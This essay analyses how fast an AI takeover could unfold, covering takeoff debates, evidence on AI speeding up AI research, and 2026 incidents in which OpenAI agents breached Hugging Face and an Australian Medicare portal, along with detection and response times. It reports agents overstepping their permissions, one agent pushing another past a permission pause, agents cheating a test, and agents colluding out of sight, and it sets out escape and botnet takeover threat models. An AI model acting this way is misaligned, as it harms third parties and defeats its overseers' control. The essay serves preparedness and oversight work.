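The factory example is the easiest to defend because it starts from real construction times. The robot calculation assumes that robots can already do a manual worker's job, which few could in 2026. The fruit fly comparison shows only that fast self-copying is physically possible. An AI might also need far fewer than 200 million robots to keep itself running, and nobody has a good estimate of the minimum.

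According to Nautilus, a robot workforce will take decades at best, because mines, power stations and transport would have to grow along with the robot factories. A commenter on *Contra EY* doubted that people would survive for more than a year after the release of an AI that could plan as well as most accountants. The commenter promised a detailed explanation, but the account was later apparently deactivated. Several years seems the most reasonable guess for the first large robot workforce, even with a superintelligence in charge, because someone has to build the early factories with existing machines and workers.

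### Attacks that need nothing new in the physical world

Luuk grants that purely digital action is an exception. A program can test an idea on a computer in a fraction of a second, run thousands of tests at once and copy itself without a factory. The hundredfold difference between digital and physical tests in his simulation may be too small, since a month-long test takes about 2.6 million times as long as a one-second test.

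His examples include automated transfers of money and changes to cloud computing systems by someone with the right credentials. If no physical step slows it down, such an action could be complete before anyone had time to stop it. The Slammer worm, which had no intelligence, spread faster than defenders could respond.

Some digital systems are slower to attack because they limit repeated attempts, require a second person's approval or have defenders who respond. Luuk doesn't think it follows from superintelligence alone that an AI would find a flaw giving it full control of any complex system. The AI would have to find such a flaw, gain the access needed to use it and act before the defenders did, and how hard that is depends on the system. If a superintelligence would always find such a flaw, he says, restricting an AI's access would ultimately be futile, and safety would depend on the AI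 not wanting to cause harm.

A digital attack is also limited to equipment that somebody has already built and connected to a network. Luuk therefore recommends putting a physical step, such as a key that a person has to turn, between computers and the most dangerous equipment.

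## Does a fast attack require a sudden jump in capability?

A fast attack doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. An AI that took ten years to become dangerous could still strike in an afternoon. Governments similarly spent decades building missiles that fly for half an hour. In *AI 2027*, AI progress accelerates without a sudden jump, and the killing still takes hours. A jump would matter mainly because people would have learned little beforehand. Gradual progress could give people more time before a superintelligence exists, and slow experiments and factories could give them more time afterward.

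### What gradual progress would give people

If AI improves gradually, people will deal with many systems that are almost able to take over the world before they face one that can. One of the weaker systems might try and fail, which would warn people of the danger. Researchers could test safety methods on these systems and survive their mistakes. There would probably also be other systems about as capable as the leading one, and people could use some of them to monitor it. People would have none of these advantages if a system leapt from below human ability to far above it.

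The time people have to respond depends on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI would attempt a takeover at 80 points but could succeed only at 100. If the best system gains 2 points a month, there are ten months in which an attempt would fail. If it gains 20 points a month, there is one. Even that month isn't certain, because developers improve their systems in steps. A company that gained 20 points a month but trained a new model every two months might go straight from 70 to 110. Its progress would look smooth on a graph, but it would never have run a system between 80 and 100, where people could learn from a failed attempt.

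Faster growth also increases the advantage a lead gives. If ability doubles every four months, a company four months ahead of its nearest rival has a system twice as able. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes its system more than 100,000 times as able.

This assumes that the weaker systems reveal their hostility. If they wait to act until they can win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, people would benefit much less from a gradual increase in capability.

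In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith separates several ideas that people tend to group together as "takeoff": progress might be fast, it might be discontinuous (faster than people would expect from past trends), one group might get far ahead of the rest, or AI might drive its own improvement. Carlsmith thinks each of these would add to the danger, partly by leaving less time to learn from mistakes, but his argument doesn't depend on any of them. Many companies could deploy power-seeking systems over many years and keep using them under competitive pressure, even after things had started to go wrong.

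### Four expectations about progress

Yudkowsky expects something close to a jump. One of his arguments comes from evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If such a modest change made such a large difference, a modest improvement to an AI might do the same. He also points to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one more to split. When the physicists raised that average to 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement in AI could cross a similar threshold.

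Christiano agrees that progress could become extremely fast but doesn't expect a sudden jump in capability. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will build one that is good at it, and companies will already be using that one. He thinks the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is misleading because evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, whereas AI companies work on useful abilities at every stage.

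In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At about 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. To double in four, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, which would be obvious to everyone and the fastest economic change in history.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction on which they differed. In 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because both men thought it unlikely and steady progress could also have produced it.

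The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Chip makers now need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as they did in the early 1970s. A self-improving AI would face the same trend, and a single slow step could delay the whole process. Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much more evidence than its supporters have offered.

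In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that after an AI method is invented, it takes a long time to turn it into products and get people to change their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too. They also think organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on less important ones, so a dangerous system would probably fail in a minor role first. On this view, even a sudden jump in capability in the laboratory needn't give an AI much more power over the world right away.

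The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had already taken up chatbots unusually quickly, often without waiting for their employers to approve. It also expected that an AI company could use AI to speed up its own research without depending on the rest of the economy. That second point weakens the comparison with electricity, because a factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory, while an AI developer can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training.

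In November 2025, members of both groups published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies developed and deployed them soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Their main remaining disagreement was over whether those stronger systems were close.

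Slow adoption protects people best from an AI that needs permission. An AI that broke into other people's computers, or persuaded its own developers to trust it, could avoid much of that delay.

### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depend on a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, prompted debate about sudden jumps in capability. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Asterisk magazine editor Clara Collier agrees that a superintelligence could well try to take over the world and might succeed, but she objects to the book's certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Collier argues that this assumes today's systems are too different from a future superintelligence to teach researchers anything useful. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she expects people to get more than one try.

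Collier complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but by 2025 it had spent years in that range.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He quoted an earlier wording of the review, which called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. Harms replied that the book's main claims, none of which is about speed, are that AI minds are strange, that developers can't reliably choose their goals, and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to want power. He also noted that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable, the AI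 in the book's story, from becoming vastly superintelligent until after humanity had lost control.

Harms argued that progress can be continuous and still fast. *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion that killed everyone. He compared a superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers can use everything they have learned about spacecraft, but they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid. He agreed that people would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, and he welcomed a long period of practice, but he said this still wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

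Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her claim about the intelligence explosion, which she called "the most extreme formulation" and no longer thought accurate. But she kept a narrower version of the objection, writing that the book's story still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level abilities and the systems before it. In that story, Sable more or less gains the ability and desire to escape overnight, and months later it is taking over the world.

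One commenter objected that Sable has the same general abilities as before and differs mostly in degree. Collier answered that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier systems, the lessons people learned from those systems should help to contain it, and if they don't, something about Sable must be radically new. A later reply disputed her account of the story. It argued that earlier versions of Sable had probably had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them, and that in any story a successful plan has to appear for the first time at some point, however gradual the progress. Three technical advances make Sable more capable, and the reply's writer thought about as many separated GPT-5 from GPT-4.

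Collier also rejected the idea that an AI becomes able to take over the world at some fixed level of intelligence, because that ability also depends on the opposition. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome will depend on what people and other AIs do while AIs are in that range.

Harms is right that an AI could be dangerous without any jump in capability, but Collier is also right that near-certain failure depends on the further assumption that years of practice with slightly weaker systems would be almost worthless. That could be true even if capability grows smoothly, because behaviour could still change suddenly. As Harms notes, an AI that can't take over has little reason to behave as if it might, so the first AI that can may also be the first to plot seriously. The book's title treats the outcome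 as certain, but whether AIs would behave this way is an open question.

William MacAskill criticised the book on similar grounds. He thought its case relied on a large, sudden leap in intelligence that it hadn't argued for, and that without the leap people could study weaker AIs and use them to help with safety research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present work insufficient rather than irrelevant, because the problem is so hard that people could make steady progress for a decade and still be nowhere near a solution.

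MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so sure that nothing short of a worldwide halt would make a difference. He suggested that people might gain time by restricting AIs they don't trust or making deals with them, and might have human-level AIs doing safety research throughout. One commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that such measures would be enough. That is a fair challenge to an optimist, but MacAskill had not promised success. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and had defended policies that would slow an intelligence explosion.

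MacAskill's best guess was that once AI could do all AI research, it would make three to five years of progress, at the 2025 pace, in one year. He gave a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger speedup. He and his opponents therefore agreed that progress could speed up greatly, and disagreed mainly about how much people could do in the time they had.

In another forum discussion, one commenter insisted that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe had always depended on a fast takeoff. A second replied that any takeoff between a week and ten years is fast enough for those arguments, because disaster is likely either way. The second commenter also thought the situation would be very different if AI spent five or more years around the human level, which a ten-year takeoff could easily allow. The claim is more convincing for takeoffs lasting between a week and a year or two. Even within that range,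 the length of the takeoff greatly affects how much warning people get. A government that needs four months to agree on a response could do so during a one-year takeoff but not during a one-week takeoff.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 researchers could look for the feedback loop in data from AI companies. That September, more than 20 of them, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The review concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, while new chip factories take years.

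Much of the argument depends on a quantity called r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, since the same chips can run more copies. If r is above 1, each doubling then comes sooner than the one before, but if r is below 1, each takes longer and progress fades.

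If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, then in the simplest version of the model each later doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. After ten doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

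Other obstacles might well slow or prevent an explosion driven by software alone, though the historical data are thin. Long training runs can take three months or more, and researchers need computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet sped up research enough to trigger one, but was probably getting close.

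Their estimates of r are evidence against Thorstad's expectation that diminishing returns will dominate, but they are too weak to refute it. The model also gives little support for a sudden jump in capability. In the model, progress becomes extremely fast, but AI still passes through every level of capability, as Christiano expects.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The condition resembles the one for the Chicago reactor. Better software affects later progress directly, by making further improvements easier or harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computers if

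(direct effect) + (effect of software on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the direct effect were 0.4 and the loop through AI ability 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would fade. Strengthening the loop to 0.7 would raise the total to 1.1, and the acceleration would then sustain itself.

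Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on Epoch AI's index of AI ability. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but the threshold requires about four times. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be strengthening.

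This result supports Thorstad's position for the present but is much weaker evidence about the future. In a separate note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that researchers have no agreed measure of how much AI research has been automated and that each company reports different statistics.

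### The dispute over Anthropic's pace

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research, Anthropic plans to have protected its models better against theft and to be monitoring everything AI does in its development work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found no sustained doubling due to AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that report with what METR disclosed about the private one. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support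 its conclusion about automated research.

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Their main conclusion, published on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the method.

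| Estimate of the new pace | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |

The figure for all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

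METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is close to Anthropic's private estimate. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the number than about how to describe it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

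Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

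A doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop now sustains itself, because progress may simply continue at the new rate without accelerating further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated the help they were getting, or much of the extra work did little to improve the models. But METR found that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

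METR's findings therefore weaken the case for expecting little feedback from AI research, and the gradual steepening fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. The findings mostly don't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a model can score far higher on well-specified tasks without gaining any more control over a hospital or an army.

### Gradual progress with little time left

The report led several forecasters to expect human-level AI researchers much sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their reactions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had thought an AI as good as the best human researchers in the field would probably arrive around 2030, but now expected one in 2027. His group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all office work before 2028. Mowshowitz took the risk seriously but thought the chance of a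 superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was below 50%.

According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause in development until safety and security were much better. Christiano has long been the best-known advocate of continuous takeoff. If Mowshowitz's account is accurate, the forecast shows that even in a continuous takeoff, people might have only a few months to learn from warning shots and from practice with weaker systems.

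Gradual progress inside an AI company might look like a sudden jump to people outside it. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could describe its recent history as a single step up, at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after. The steeper trend becomes clear only with the unreleased models included, and Anthropic finished training three of those between July and October 2026. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, including work with unreleased models.

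## How fast do AI agents act today, and how fast are they noticed?

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in about an hour, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days inside the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible for the attack.

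The agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them, and the harm was digital and limited. But both incidents have public dates, so we can directly compare how long the agents took with how long people took.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that got stuck began looking for help outside the test, including on the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

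| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads staff to take the affected system offline. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and a day later agents have internet access again. |
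| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI's staff. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models involved. |

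Some accounts date OpenAI's discovery to 19 July and others to 20 July, because it happened in two steps. The alert on 19 July concerned agents in OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

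Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The break-in had begun the previous Saturday, so detection probably took two to five days. The agents had worked through the weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

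OpenAI could have acted earlier. Its staff first saw agents misbehaving about six and a half weeks before the break-in, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July came 14 and 6 days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, since nobody had attacked Hugging Face on this scale before. But poor internal communication caused part of the delay. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' messages or didn't understand why they mattered.

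Staff responded to the outage by taking the system offline on the day of the alert and rebuilding it. They did not yet fully understand the problem, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and using the internet again.

Containment took longer than the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. Containment took nine days even though the models were on OpenAI's own computers and there was no sign that they were resisting.

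### How fast did the agents work?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. More than 50 were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first message, on the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

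The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or about nine a minute. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need almost five working weeks to read them all. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which the investigators describe as often unreliable.

The attack itself looks less superhuman when measured in actions. Hugging Face's technical timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations before the break-in, or one every 22 seconds on average. On the busiest day, 11 July, there were 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

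Eight people who each entered one command a minute for eight hours a day could match the overall total in the same four and a half days, though they would have little time to think between commands and would not work at night. If all 700 agents contributed, each took only about 25 of the recorded actions on average. The log may be incomplete, but the pace seems to have come largely from many agents working at once.

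Much of the agents' work was wasted. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their actions failed. The agents also sometimes got in one another's way. They found a general way to cheat on OpenAI's test within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. But they believed the scoring system would check how they had got their answers, and despite their speed, they spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

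Even so, some decisions left people little time to intervene. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised it had no permission to run its code on Hugging Face's computers. Another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A person watching the messages live might have stopped them in that time, but nobody was watching.

It isn't clear that anyone's defences ended the attack. METR found that it wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research computers there.

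There is little direct evidence of how fast agents work compared with people. Tests often describe a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, which doesn't show how long the AI took. The best comparison from this incident comes from the defender, Hugging Face, which used AI to analyse the record of the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It gives no exact figures, so the gain could have been fivefold or fiftyfold. The first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to another model.

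### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in universal time), based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

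The government's systems didn't detect the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the email came 84 days after the agent first got in, about 2,000 times as long as the breach itself took.

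The email went to an address for public tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They read it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began investigating the claim on Monday. The agency told Australia's national cyber security centre on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

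Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch".

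OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, which couldn't fix the weakness without knowing about it. Some delay before telling the public can be reasonable, because an announcement may help other attackers before anyone has fixed the weakness, but that doesn't explain the delay in telling the agency.

### Time to act, notice and tell

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April. Each case involved a single agent working alone, according to AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026).

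| Incident | Time to act | Time to notice | Time to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | about 2½ days | Hugging Face: 2 to 5 days; OpenAI: 9 days | Hugging Face told the public within 5 days of the break-in; OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later |
| Medicare | about 1 hour | OpenAI: up to 55 days; the government: only when OpenAI told it | at least 29 more days to tell the agency; about 14 weeks from breach to public announcement |
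| Anthropic's three breaches | unclear | unclear | 3 to 4 months from the earliest breach to public disclosure |

The longest delays were in noticing and reporting the breaches. In the Medicare case, the agent's speed hardly mattered. If it had worked ten times slower, the breach would have taken ten hours, and OpenAI would still have needed weeks to find it.

Speed probably mattered at Hugging Face. At a tenth of the speed, the agents would have needed 25 days to do what they did in two and a half. If Hugging Face had still noticed within five days, it could have interrupted the attack with most of the work unfinished. But a slower attack might have taken longer to notice, because it would have produced fewer suspicious events each day. Comparing the two cases suggests that faster detection would have helped in both, and that slower agents would have helped mainly at Hugging Face.

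These incidents may also make detection look faster than it usually is, because the delay can't be measured for breaches that no one has found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare case only because it went back through old records.

### Could agents take over the internet within a year?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks much worse incidents could come soon. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he called for slower AI development and wrote that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026).

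In the passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei says a swarm of AI agents could use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and says agents might have this ability in 6 to 12 months. He doesn't predict that the takeover will happen or say how long it would last.

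Amodei accepts that the attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, since the company responded by delaying large training runs and tightening its security.

Other experts put more of the blame on the people running the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that its security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, saw the attack as an example of negligence rather than of a highly capable AI going rogue.

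OpenAI's own findings support them. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. It also ran its automatic monitoring on records of the incident and found that the monitoring would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its public products are safe, but these results also make its failure to use such monitoring in July look worse, because monitoring might have alerted staff while the attack was happening.

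Amodei replies that the incident should not be treated as one company's failure, because similar but less serious ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, attributing the incident to negligence offers little reassurance. Even if one company corrected its mistakes, the public would be safe only if every other company with comparable agents did the same.

But the incidents do little to support Amodei's timetable. The agents at Hugging Face spent two and a half days getting into parts of one company's systems. They also didn't create the swarm themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its test, and more joined the attack as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. A swarm that set out to take over the internet would have to find its own computing power or keep its owner from noticing how much it was using.

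John Thickstun of Cornell doubts that many data centres could host an escaped model. He says he would worry more if there were evidence that these models could copy themselves onto other systems. His objection is weaker against a botnet, because the hijacked computers could run simple programs while the AI stayed in one data centre. The AI's owner could then stop it by switching off that data centre, if somebody had noticed what it was doing.

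Defenders may not be ready in 6 to 12 months either. Gulf News reports that a large company such as Google could strengthen its defences, but that small companies, schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to repair software and build protection. Amodei's dates depend mostly on how fast he expects agents to improve, and we can't determine that rate from the incidents of 2026. Misra and Guerrero-Saade have the better explanation of what went wrong in July, but many organisations that a more capable swarm might attack have weaker security than OpenAI and would probably take longer to notice an attack.

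## How much time would people need to notice, decide and respond?

Responding to a hostile AI would take at least six steps. People would have to detect the problem, verify its cause, decide what to do, contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses nearly the same list, which follows the usual procedure for computer break-ins. Nobody has gone through all six steps with a hostile AI, so the times in the table come from other emergencies.

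| Step | What people have to do | How long it took in one real case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | notice a sign of trouble | up to 55 days for OpenAI to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal |
| Verification | work out the cause | 17 days until a contractor explained why US flights had stopped in November 2026 |
| Decision | agree on a response | 30 days from the first public report of COVID-19 to the WHO's declaration of an emergency |
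| Containment | stop the system from acting or spreading | 9 days for OpenAI to shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack |
| Removal | find and delete every copy | more than 6 years, and still unfinished, for a computer worm called Conficker |
| Recovery | restore what the attack or the response damaged | days after the faulty CrowdStrike update |

Adding these times would be misleading, because they come from different events and some steps can overlap. Removal and recovery can also continue after the danger has peaked. If containment holds, people need to finish only the first four steps within the warning time.

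### Noticing the problem and finding its cause

AI companies would probably see the first signs of a hostile system, because they test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that outsiders do little to check this work and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can run and modify an open model without supervision. Experts also disagree about which warning signs matter, so a company could record the crucial sign without recognising it.

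Once people notice that something is wrong, they have to find out who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which researchers and current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers during an imaginary cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. RAND ran the exercise four times with different players, and each time the debate centered on who was responsible.

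The players thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but work with China at once to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI, and the government could hardly do both. In the script, they learned a week later that AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The week was part of the script, not an estimate of how long an investigation would take.

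The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These could begin before anyone had identified the attacker.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of technical failures in the United States showed how long verification can take. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, and flights stopped across the country the next day. The L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified network had trouble over the following days.

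On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a technology expert had blamed "super intelligence" for the recent US outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains that the Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, so Mullin was not claiming that a superintelligence had attacked the country. The expert suggested that AI programs that rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. He didn't name the expert or offer any technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026).

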